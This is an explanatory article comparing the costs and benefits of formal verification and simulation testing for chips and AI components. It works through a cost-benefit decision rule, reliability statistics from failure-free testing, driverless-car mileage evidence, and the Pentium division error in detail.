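# Costs and benefits of formal verification versus simulation testing for hardware and AI components

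## What does each method establish about a component?

Formal verification and simulation testing both check a component's design before anyone relies on it. A component is a part of a system with a definable boundary, such as the divider circuit in a processor, a neural network that controls a vehicle, or the program that decides whether a user may open a file. Simulation testing runs a model of the component on chosen or random inputs and compares its behaviour with what the designers expect. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a model of the component satisfies its specification for all permitted inputs. The specification is the precise statement of what the component must do, including the assumptions about its surroundings.

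Chip makers have used the two methods together for decades because late corrections are so expensive. They may have to manufacture a faulty chip again, whereas a software company can send out a corrected program. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal et al., 2009) reports that most Intel processors of the previous ten years contained parts that had been formally verified, usually in addition to a full programme of simulation.

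### From specification to chip

*Forbench* (Yang, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiplier that takes two numbers, a and b, and a signal called start. When start goes high, the circuit reads both numbers and begins to multiply them. One to eight clock cycles later, it puts the product on an output called result and, in the same cycle, raises a signal called valid to show that the product is ready. This description, together with the width of the numbers and the rules for when start may go high again, is the specification.

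An engineer next writes the circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which resembles a program and states what each storage element will hold in the next clock cycle, given what it holds now. Software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates, and other tools place the gates and wires on the silicon (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*). The company then sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Engineers test the first chips that come back, and if they find a serious error, the company may need another round of manufacturing, called a respin.

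Respins are common. In Siemens EDA's industry survey, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Logic errors are a major cause, but firmware, power and timing problems also contribute.

Simulation and proof both start with the RTL. Equivalence checking, a different kind of proof, comes later and shows that the gates compute the same function as the RTL. Its use is largely settled. Seger's *Formal Hardware Verification* (2015) reported that Intel put 100% of a design through equivalence checking before tape-out and that every design engineer could run the tools. The open choice between proof and testing therefore concerns the earlier step of checking whether the RTL meets its specification.

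### Simulation testing

To test the multiplier, an engineer writes a program that sets `a` to 6 and `b` to 7, raises `start`, waits for `valid` and checks that `result` is 42. The expected answer comes from a reference model, a separate and simpler description of correct behaviour. This model is one line of code for a multiplier, but a simulator of the complete instruction set for an Intel processor.

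Engineers choose test inputs in several ways. In a directed test, they pick a specific case, such as zero times the largest number. Directed tests are easy to write and understand, but Seger notes that complete checking would need an almost infinite number of them. Random tests reach combinations nobody would have thought of, but spend most of their running time on uninteresting ones. Most industrial teams use an approach between these two, according to *NOVA* (2025), a paper on test selection. They write constraints that describe legal and interesting inputs, and a solver generates random inputs that satisfy them.

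Coverage is the share of listed situations that the tests have exercised. The list can come from the design code, where tests should exercise every line, condition, branch and signal change at least once. Engineers can also write the list themselves, including every interesting scenario they can think of. Kaivola and colleagues explain that teams using this second kind of list hope that random tests which hit all the listed scenarios will also hit most of the unlisted ones. They report that the practice produces designs with remarkably few bugs.

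A full coverage score can still leave most inputs untested. Suppose the multiplier's two inputs are each 8 bits wide, and the coverage list consists of the eight possible delays plus the smallest and largest products. Ten tests could cover every item and leave 65,526 of the 65,536 input pairs untried. Full scores are also hard to reach. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processors, tracked coverage across the main units of the open-source Rocket processor and found that it levelled off, after which intensive manual work brought only marginal gains.

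A simulator can test an 8-bit multiplier on every pair of inputs, but it cannot do the same for much larger operands. An Intel floating-point instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2^160 possible input pairs, or about 1.5 × 10^48. A processor that tested one pair per cycle at 2.66 GHz, the launch speed of the Core i7, would need about 10^31 years to test them all.

A full-chip simulation of Intel's Core i7 typically runs at 2 to 3 cycles a second, according to Kaivola and colleagues, so one simulation would take roughly 30 to 40 years to reproduce a second of the chip's work. Intel ran many simulations at once on a large server farm, but all the cycles it simulated before tape-out amounted to no more than a few minutes of running time on one real processor. Simulating one section of the chip at a time is considerably faster, so Intel did most of its testing that way.

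Emulation narrows the speed gap between software simulation and a real chip. Engineers load the design onto special hardware, often chips with reconfigurable wiring, that reproduces the circuit's behavior cycle by cycle. *GSIM* (2025), a paper on faster simulators, gives a few thousand cycles a second as the typical limit for large designs in software. Emulators reach the megahertz range, according to *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026). At one million cycles a second, emulating one second of a Core i7's operation takes about 44 minutes, which is fast enough for a team to start an operating system and run real programs before the chip is made. The equipment is extremely expensive, and each run still tests only one sequence of inputs.

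### Formal verification

A proof replaces the sample with a statement about every case. Write A(x) for the assumption that an input sequence x is permitted, M(x) for the behaviour of the model on x, and S for the specification. The theorem has this form:

for every x, if A(x) holds, then M(x) satisfies S.

Several techniques can establish such a statement, and large projects combine them.

Symbolic simulation runs the circuit on letters instead of numbers. If an adder receives the unknown value X on one input and 1 on the other, its output is the expression X + 1, which covers every possible value of X. With the letters a and b as inputs, a solver can check whether any values would make the output differ from a + b. If none would, a single run has shown that the adder is correct for every pair of inputs. When Yang and colleagues simulated 100 clock cycles of Rocket, an ordinary simulator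 took 0.01 seconds for one set of inputs, and their symbolic tool took about 11 seconds for all possible inputs. The guarantee covers only those 100 cycles. Expressions can also grow until the computer runs out of memory or time, and engineers at Intel had to split the proof into smaller steps for multiplication and division instructions.

Model checking explores the states a system can reach. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of two processes that share a resource and must never use it together. Two bits describe the state, with a 1 for each process that is using the resource. The system starts at 00 and can move to 01 or 10 and back again. A model checker visits these three states and finds no route to the forbidden state 11, which proves the rule. If the system also has a faulty move from 10 to 11, the checker returns the path 00, 10, 11,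 which an engineer can replay to find the mistake. The obstacle is the number of states. A counter with n bits needs only about n gates but has 2^n states.

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. For the faulty system and k = 2, the tool builds this formula:

I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ T(s1, s2) ∧ (B(s0) ∨ B(s1) ∨ B(s2))

Here I means "is a starting state", T means "can move to", B means "is a bad state", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A solver searches for three states that make the formula true, and 00, 10, 11 does so. If the solver finds none, the system is safe for two steps but may fail at the third. The search is a full proof only when the bound k is large enough to cover every reachable state. One step is enough for the correct version of this example, but for realistic designs the necessary bound is often too hard to compute or too large to check.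 Engineers therefore use the technique mostly to find errors.

In theorem proving, a person guides a program through a chain of logical inferences, and the program checks each one. To verify an adder of unspecified width, the person first proves that a 1-bit adder is correct, and then that adding one more bit to any correct adder gives another correct adder. Together these results cover every width, which no finite list of cases could do. Such proofs can take considerable work. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* describes Cohn's work in the 1980s on Viper, a deliberately simple British microprocessor for safety-critical uses. Her proofs about one level of its design took several million elementary inferences.

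### What a proof depends on

A formal proof depends first on the specification. For the multiplier, an engineer might naturally require that valid and the correct product appear together within one to eight cycles after start. Yang and colleagues show that a wrong circuit can meet this requirement. The circuit raises valid one cycle early, with the wrong number on the output, and gives the correct pairing a cycle later. The requirement holds because the correct pairing arrives in time, but any neighbouring circuit that read the output at the first valid signal has already taken the wrong number. A sound requirement has to constrain the first cycle in which valid is high.

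No tool can remove the risk that a specification is wrong. Biere and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether a specification fully captures what its writer meant. Foretellix, a company that makes testing tools, wrote in a 2015 blog post that specifications and models are code too and have their own bugs. Intel's Core i7 proofs missed five errors, three of them because the specifications were wrong.

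A proof also rests on assumptions about the component's surroundings. For the multiplier, one might be that the start signal stays low during a calculation. If a neighbouring circuit breaks that rule, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the multiplier in that chip. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no input satisfies them all and the tool can then "prove" anything. Intel turned each assumption into an automatic check that ran during full-chip simulation, which provided evidence about the assumptions that the proof could not. Kaivola and colleagues call this extremely useful, and it led them to correct many assumptions.

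A proof also depends on how faithfully the model represents the design. Cohn had to translate part of Viper's design from a diagram into logic, and in her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible-looking results from the flawed version before noticing the mistake by chance. Current tools avoid this kind of mistake by generating the model directly from the RTL, but the model still describes only logic. Paulson (2023), in *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, defends that as a sensible simplification and adds that designers must use other tools for everything it leaves out. Buyers may not hear about these limits. Promotional material claimed a proof of Viper's gate-level design, although Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near that level.

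Finally, people who rely on a proof have to trust the checker and the operating system and computer it runs on. Cohn reports a proposal to reduce how much they must trust by exporting proofs in a standard format, so that a second program at another site could check them, which is generally much easier than finding them.

### What each method misses

Testing misses errors that appear only on inputs nobody tried. If a fraction q of inputs triggers an error, N independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, which is close to e^(−qN) for small q. An error that affects one input in a thousand has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 tests, while one that affects one input in a trillion has a 99.9% chance of surviving a billion tests. Constraints and biased inputs raise q for errors that engineers already suspect, but do little for errors nobody imagined. Testing can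 also accept a wrong output if the reference model contains the same mistake as the design.

A proof rules out rare errors as well as common ones, but only in behavior that the specification covers. Viper's top-level specification described how the processor executes instructions but omitted what happens when an operator resets it. A flawless proof against that specification could have held for a chip that reset incorrectly every time.

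Neither formal verification nor RTL simulation can rule out physical faults, such as weak signals or manufacturing defects, because both use a logical description of the design that does not include them. Tests on the manufactured chip can reveal these faults and run at full speed, but engineers can see and control far less of what happens inside the chip than in simulation.

Other failures arise between components. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a product can still fail when hardware, firmware and power management interact under real workloads, even if every block is correct, coverage is complete and all the formal properties are proved. Different teams may have checked those parts separately, and sometimes nobody wrote down how they should behave together until the first chips arrived.

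## How can the costs and benefits be put in one calculation?

A company that already plans to test a component needs to know whether a proof would catch enough of the remaining errors to justify its cost. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs have not been worth their cost for most software, because the bugs they would eliminate are expected to cost less than the proofs. A proof can still be worth its cost for a single component, and a short formula shows what that depends on.

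### The decision rule

Formal verification is worth adding when its extra cost is less than the average loss it would prevent:

ΔC < Σ (p × s × d × L)

The Σ means the right-hand side is a sum over classes of error. For a chip, one class might be errors that force a recall and another, errors that force a respin.

The extra cost, ΔC, is the labour, tools, computing and delay that formal verification adds to the testing plan, minus the cost of any testing it replaces. Darbari (2018), in *Doc Formal*, lists the main items, including tool licences, training, computing time, debugging and engineers' time. He runs a company that sells formal verification services, and he argues that the investment lowers total costs but gives no project budget to support this. Some of his items are savings. On one project, an engineer had spent about three weeks working through an emulation run to find a faulty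 counter, and Darbari reproduced the fault with one minute of computing on a formal tool. A full account would also include the time Darbari spent preparing the formal run.

The residual probability, p, is the chance that an error of a given class survives the planned testing and causes a loss. A company can start estimating p from its records of similar components, but it should count only errors that got past testing. If a proof exposes 20 errors and the planned tests would have caught 19 of them before tape-out, the proof has prevented only one escape.

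A proof effort can prevent an error from escaping only if the specification covers the error and the effort exposes it. The scope share, s, is the fraction of errors that would otherwise escape that the specification covers. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the proof effort exposes a covered error. A company could estimate both by reviewing errors that escaped from earlier designs. If the planned specification would have covered 30 out of 40 such errors, s is 75%, and if the proofs would have exposed 27 of those 30, d is 90%. The detection probability is usually below 100% because engineers leave some proofs unfinished or rely on assumptions that turn out to be false.

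Even an unbroken record of success leaves some doubt about d. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore justify about 92%. Most companies lack even that record. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

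The loss, L, is the cost of an escaped error, including replacements, lost sales and legal claims. Anyone who gives a figure for L should also say who bears it because, as Kleppmann notes, users often bear the cost of bugs that developers leave behind.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company designing a chip could add a proof of one component for $6m. After the planned testing, the component still has a 2% chance of causing a $500m recall and a 30% chance of causing a $10m respin. The proof would prevent 70% of the recalls and 50% of the respins. The 70% might come from a specification that covers 87.5% of the relevant errors and a proof effort that exposes 80% of those.

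| Error class | p | s × d | L | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2% | 70% | $500m | $7m |
| Respin | 30% | 50% | $10m | $1.5m |
| Total | | | | $8.5m |

The benefit exceeds the cost by $2.5m, so the proof is financially worthwhile. If the chance of a recall were 1%, the benefit would fall to $3.5m + $1.5m = $5m, which is less than the $6m cost. The proof breaks even when p × 0.7 × $500m + $1.5m = $6m, where p is the chance of a recall, which gives a p of about 1.3%.

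The company can also calculate the break-even loss, at which formal verification just pays for itself, as ΔC / (p × s × d). If recalls were the only concern, this would be $6m / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $429m. A company that cannot put an exact price on a recall may still be able to judge whether it would cost more than that.

Suppose the company instead uses the proof to replace $3m of testing, which cuts ΔC to $3m. Some of those tests would have caught errors outside the specification, so dropping them raises the chance of a recall by one percentage point. That adds $5m to the expected loss and reduces the benefit to $3.5m. The net gain falls from $2.5m with every test kept to $0.5m. Dropping a test makes sense only if it saves more than the expected cost of the errors that only that test would catch.

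### How the loss grows with time

An error usually costs more the later someone finds it. In the talk *Chips with Confidence*, Intel engineer O'Leary (2016) put the cost of a bug at about $1,000 early in RTL development, rising through $1m to $1bn once the product is on the market. These are round powers of ten on a slide, without supporting data, but the top figure is plausible. Intel announced a $475m charge in 1995 for the Pentium division flaw, and O'Leary cites a 2003 analysis that put the cost of a similar bug reaching the market at $12bn, because Intel was selling so many more chips by then.

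The scale means that a proof can save money even on errors that testing would eventually have caught. Suppose the proof in the invented example exposes three errors at a cost of $1,000 each, and the tests would have found them later at $1m each. The company saves almost $3m, which cuts ΔC from $6m to about $3m, and the proof now pays for itself even if the chance of a recall is only 1%. The company loses this saving if the engineers finish the proof just before tape-out, because the tests will already have found those errors at the higher cost.

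### What a run of successful tests shows

A company may try to estimate p from a long series of tests with no failures. If the component fails in a fraction q of trials, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − q)^n, as before. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of passing them all satisfies:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so:

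q ≈ 3/n

Under the zero-failure rule, 3,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that claim would also need an estimate of how likely different rates were before the tests began.

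The bound applies to a single use, whereas p in the decision rule covers the product's whole life. If customers will use the component M times in total and any failure would trigger a recall, keeping p below 2% requires q to be below about 0.02/M. Under the zero-failure rule, the company would need about 150 × M trials to show this, or about 150 times its customers' total use.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars match that rate takes 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a fatality. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report, describes a fatal crash in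 September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. Testers should define failure before they start counting, because the definition determines whether that crash counts as a failure of Waymo's software.

The zero-failure rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that an insurance institute studied Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024. Half had happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A good record on slow streets is weak evidence about safety on motorways. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in one setting could replace only about 120 in a new one, even though the new setting contained fewer difficult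 situations.

Changing the component raises the same difficulty. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has driven 69 million miles, enough to support a safety claim, before its maker updates it. The new version still needs about 19 million further miles without a fatality if an assessor is 99% confident that it is at least as safe as the old one, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

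Tests should also be independent, because a thousand near-copies provide little more evidence than one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can become less confident as successes accumulate. Testers must also record failures in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records that show when a vehicle's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

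### Can testing establish very low failure rates?

Some components must be so reliable that the zero-failure rule requires an impossible amount of testing. For critical aircraft systems, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

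*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is more than 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

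The two NASA researchers also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent bugs appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had.

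The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later set of versions might do better, but showing this would again take an infeasible amount of testing.

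A proof still depends on its specification and its model of the design, so these arguments do not establish that proof is the better method. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where proofs already did so. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot show which development method works best at such low failure rates, so engineers have to choose by extrapolation or by reasoning without experiments. Engineers therefore cannot measure either p or d in the decision rule for the most critical components.

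Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They add that slow systems usually need longer to process each input, so these figures are optimistic.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer test runs practical, and the main doubt in those runs was whether the test equipment and the expected answers were correct. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that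 one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding safety level, while another recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Evidence from outside the tests can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues imagine a developer who aims to make a car 100 times safer than a human driver and, before road testing begins, is 90% confident of having succeeded, which means odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the developer needs odds of 19 to 1, so the road tests need only roughly double the odds. This takes 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. A developer who starts with only 10% confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

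The initial confidence needs a sound basis, and formal verification can supply part of it. A driverless car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that system more easily than the neural networks that normally drive. If the proof saves millions of miles of road testing, the company should subtract the cost of that testing from ΔC.

Testers can also learn more from each test than whether the component passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied AI systems that generate text and may give different answers to the same request. They measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so, and used the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst case in a much larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000,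 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the tests of worst-case risk, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that users' requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. The sampling method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) needed about a tenth as many answers as ordinary random sampling to reach similar estimates of such probabilities.

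### Delay, reuse and aversion to risk

Delay can raise both the cost and the benefit of the proof. Suppose each week of delay costs the company in the invented example $2m in lost profit. If the proof holds up tape-out by two weeks, ΔC rises from $6m to $10m, which is more than the $8.5m benefit. But a respin also delays the product. A respin that takes 13 weeks costs $36m in total instead of $10m, so the benefit of preventing respins rises from $1.5m to $5.4m. The total benefit is then $12.4m, which is more than the $10m ΔC. The company may avoid the two-week delay if some engineers can work on the proof while others run the tests.

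Reuse spreads the cost of a proof over several products. O'Leary reports that many of Intel's proofs about arithmetic circuits descend from work on the Pentium 4, and says that "the cost of verifying is less important than the cost of re-verifying". Intel keeps signal names and timing details in a separate layer, so engineers can adapt a proof to a new design without rewriting all of it. Suppose the first proof costs $6m and adapting it to each of three later chips costs $2m. With a 1% chance of a recall, each of the four proofs brings a benefit of $5m. Together they cost $12m and bring $20m, so the series is worth its cost even though the first proof alone is not. This assumes that the later chips would be just as risky without a proof, but a circuit that has already worked for years in an earlier chip may be less likely to cause a recall.

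The decision rule treats a 1% chance of losing $500m as equal to a certain loss of $5m. A company worth $600m may consider the 1% chance worse, because a recall would destroy most of its value. Economists often represent this attitude with logarithmic utility, in which each halving of wealth is equally bad. On that assumption, the company would pay about $7.4m to cut the chance of a recall from 1% to 0.3%, although the reduction is worth only $3.5m on average. It should therefore buy the $6m proof that the decision rule ruled out. A company worth $100bn would pay barely more than $3.5m for the same reduction.

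### Why the rare, large loss dominates

In the worked example, a respin is 15 times as likely as a recall, but preventing recalls accounts for $7m of the $8.5m benefit. Changing the chance of a recall by one percentage point changes the benefit by $3.5m, compared with $50,000 for a respin.

The company also knows much less about recalls than about respins. If its last 20 designs each had a 30% chance of a respin from this component, it has probably seen about six and can estimate that chance reasonably well. If each had a 2% chance of a recall, it has probably seen none. For 20 designs without a recall, the exact form of the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the chance of a recall, but the same record is consistent with a chance of 0.1%. The benefit of the proof is about $50m at the higher figure and less than $2m at the lower one. The loss from a recall is uncertain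 too, because it depends on how many chips the company has sold before someone finds the error.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) call this kind of doubt epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty in people's beliefs about the world, and note that more evidence can reduce it but will rarely eliminate it. A company can still decide by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that p is 0.1% and a 20% chance that p is 9.6%. The average is 2%, which gives the original benefit of $8.5m and justifies the proof. If the company used only the most likely value, 0.1%, it would reject the proof. If it used the 14% upper bound, it would approve a proof costing eight times as much.

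About four-fifths of the benefit in this calculation comes from the 20% chance that the component is much riskier than it seems. The 20% figure is a judgement about the design and its designers, and the company could not check that figure without far more testing than it can afford.

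## What have undetected hardware errors cost?

Companies rarely publish what an undetected error cost them, so arguments for formal verification rely on a few public cases. The best known is the division error in Intel's Pentium processor, for which Intel took a $475m charge. The error is also unusually well documented. Outside engineers inferred the faulty circuit's behavior from its wrong answers, and Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, recovered the circuit's contents by examining the transistors under a microscope.

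### How the Pentium divides

Intel's 486 processor produced one binary digit of a quotient per clock cycle. For its successor, the Pentium, released in 1993, Intel chose a faster method called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. The Pentium's version of SRT resembles long division in base four, so each step yields two binary digits.

The hard part of long division is guessing the next digit. SRT division allows a guess that is slightly too high, because the next digit can be negative. In decimal terms, if the answer is 29 and someone writes 3 as the first digit instead of 2, they can write −1 as the next digit, since 30 − 1 = 29.

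Write d for the divisor, which the circuit scales to lie between 1 and 2, and p for the partial remainder, the amount still to be divided. At each step the circuit picks a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and computes:

new p = 4 × (p − q × d)

The method works only while p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. At the upper limit the correct digit is 2, and the new p is 4 × (8d/3 − 2d), which is 8d/3 again. Any smaller digit would push p out of range, and the circuit could not recover.

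The Pentium finds q in a table of 2,048 entries. The row is p rounded down to a multiple of 1/8, and the column is d rounded down to a multiple of 1/16. A division should never reach entries above the 8d/3 limit, and Intel filled them with 0. But Intel placed the boundary between the 2s and these unused 0s slightly too low, so 16 entries that should have held 2 held 0. Other choices in the table's design happened to make 11 of them unreachable, but a division could still reach the other five.

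The misplaced boundary seems to come from a trick that speeds up subtraction. The circuit stores p as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries, and adds only their leading digits when it looks up the row, so the result can be one row too low. Designers allow for this by lowering some of the table's boundaries by 1/8, but they must not lower the top one. Shirriff concludes that Intel did.

### A wrong quotient, step by step

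Tim Coe, who designed floating-point circuits at another company, found one of the worst cases, 4195835 / 3145727. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) explains the arithmetic behind such errors.

After scaling, the divisor is just under 1.5, so p can come close to 4, as it does at the ninth step. The right digit is 2, which would make the new p about 4 × (4 − 3), or 4. The Pentium reads a 0 from the table instead, so it subtracts nothing and multiplies by 4, which gives almost 16. The register can hold only values from −8 to 8 and wraps around at the ends, so the new p becomes about 0 instead of about 4.

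By that point the circuit has multiplied by 4 eight times. It had scaled the original dividend to about 1, so the loss relative to that dividend is 4/4^8, or one part in 16,384. The Pentium therefore returns about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Anyone could check this by multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3145727, which gives 4195579, 256 less than the original dividend.

### How often did it go wrong?

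The flawed Pentium processor got about one in 9 billion divisions wrong when dividing random double-precision numbers. The numbers users divide are not random, and Intel and IBM disagreed about how often users would encounter an error. *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, Intel's white paper by Sharangpani and Barton (1994), estimated one error every 27,000 years for a typical user. IBM estimated one every 24 days for a spreadsheet user, a rate about 400,000 times higher.

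Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The Los Angeles Times' *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?* reported that IBM thought one division in 100 million would go wrong. At that rate, IBM's figure of one error every 24 days implies about 4.2 million divisions a day. IBM's error rate was therefore 90 times Intel's, and its workload about 4,200 times Intel's. With Intel's error rate and IBM's workload, a user would have met an error roughly every six years.

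Intel and IBM both had an interest in the answer, since IBM sold a competing processor. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel and thinks IBM picked numbers that were likely to trigger the error. Pratt's experiments show how much the error rate depends on which numbers are divided. He started with a store containing only the number 1, repeatedly did random arithmetic on its contents and put the results back. In 50 million divisions he saw 12 errors, or one in about 4 million. A thirteenth error then combined with the remains of an earlier one and led to about 1,700 wrong results before the effect died out.

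Errors were far more common when the numbers were slightly below whole numbers. Pratt took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by another. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Shirriff replies that people who start with such corrupted numbers can hardly care about a little more inaccuracy. That may be true of many spreadsheets, but it does not help a company estimate p in the decision rule, because the same fault in the same chip gives very different values of p depending on what customers calculate.

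### Why did testing miss it?

Under the zero-failure rule, about 27 billion random divisions would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Each division takes 34 steps, so before tape-out, a simulator running at 3,000 clock cycles a second would have needed almost ten years to run them. Pratt estimates that 9 billion divisions take 75 minutes of division time on a finished Pentium, so 27 billion would take under four hours, plus the time to check the answers.

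Intel's own testing found the Pentium's division error in May 1994, about a year after the chip went on sale. An afternoon of random divisions on an early chip would probably have found it before the launch. Intel would still have had to pay for a respin, but far less than the $475m that the error cost. People cite this case more often than any other in favour of formal verification, but it also supports better random testing.

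Pratt explains why a carefully designed set of tests could miss the error. Engineers who want full coverage try to test every table entry that a division can reach. If they wrongly believe an entry is unreachable, they write no test for it, so the tests cannot reveal the mistake. Random inputs are more likely to expose the error because they do not depend on what the engineers believe.

The Pentium also contained a circuit to test the table. It stepped through the possible addresses in a scrambled order and combined the outputs into a checksum, which would almost certainly be wrong if the factory had made a faulty table. Shirriff points out that this test could not catch the division error, because the chip held exactly the values Intel had intended and the error was in those values.

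Pratt's other lesson is that manual verification has negative value. Proofs checked by hand are unreliable, he argues, yet they reassure engineers enough that a machine-checked proof no longer seems worth the trouble. The argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence that it applies to the Pentium. Robert Colwell, who led the design of a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table shortly before release, relying on a faulty proof, and that the testers trusted the engineers. Shirriff doubts this account. Colwell describes a table carried over from the 486, which had no such table, and the Pentium's version had eight unused rows that anyone trying to save space would have removed first.

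### A copying error or a mathematical one?

In its white paper, Intel instead attributed the error to a script that left out a few entries while transferring a correct table to the chip's design. Shirriff does not believe this because the 16 missing entries follow a wrong boundary line along the whole top edge of the table, which a mathematical mistake would produce and an accidental omission would not. Pratt had also suspected a mathematical mistake from the pattern of wrong answers. Shirriff thinks Intel's statement may be technically true if the "script" was the program that calculated the table.

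The two accounts call for different proofs. If a script had damaged a correct table, engineers could have found the error by proving that the chip's table matched the original. If the original was wrong, that proof would have succeeded and the error would have stayed. Only a proof against the mathematics of division would have exposed it:

for every permitted p and d, the digit q in the table keeps the new p between −8d/3 and 8d/3.

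Checking this property for all 2,048 entries in the division table is a small problem for a computer. Edelman (1996), who analysed the mathematics of the error, describes an automated method by Bryant that does this, but adds that engineers might not have been able to use it directly on the Pentium. He also warns against concluding that SRT dividers are too complicated to test.

A logic proof could have caught the Pentium error if someone had written the right specification. Intel corrected the error by filling every unused entry in the table with 2, which removed the jagged boundary and let the table fit in 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

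### What did the $475m pay for?

When Intel found the error in its Pentium chip, it judged the problem trivial and quietly corrected later chips. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, and he emailed magazines and colleagues. After the story spread, Intel offered replacements only to customers who could persuade it that they needed the accuracy. This angered users far more than the error had. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, and Intel's shares closed almost 4% lower. A week later Intel agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked.

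Shirriff found only one person who seems to have noticed the error in real use, Nicely. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler also wrote a software routine that recognised risky divisors and avoided every error by multiplying both numbers by a constant before dividing. The $475m is therefore what it cost Intel to replace chips and repair its reputation. Wrong answers probably did much less damage, although any that nobody noticed would not be counted.

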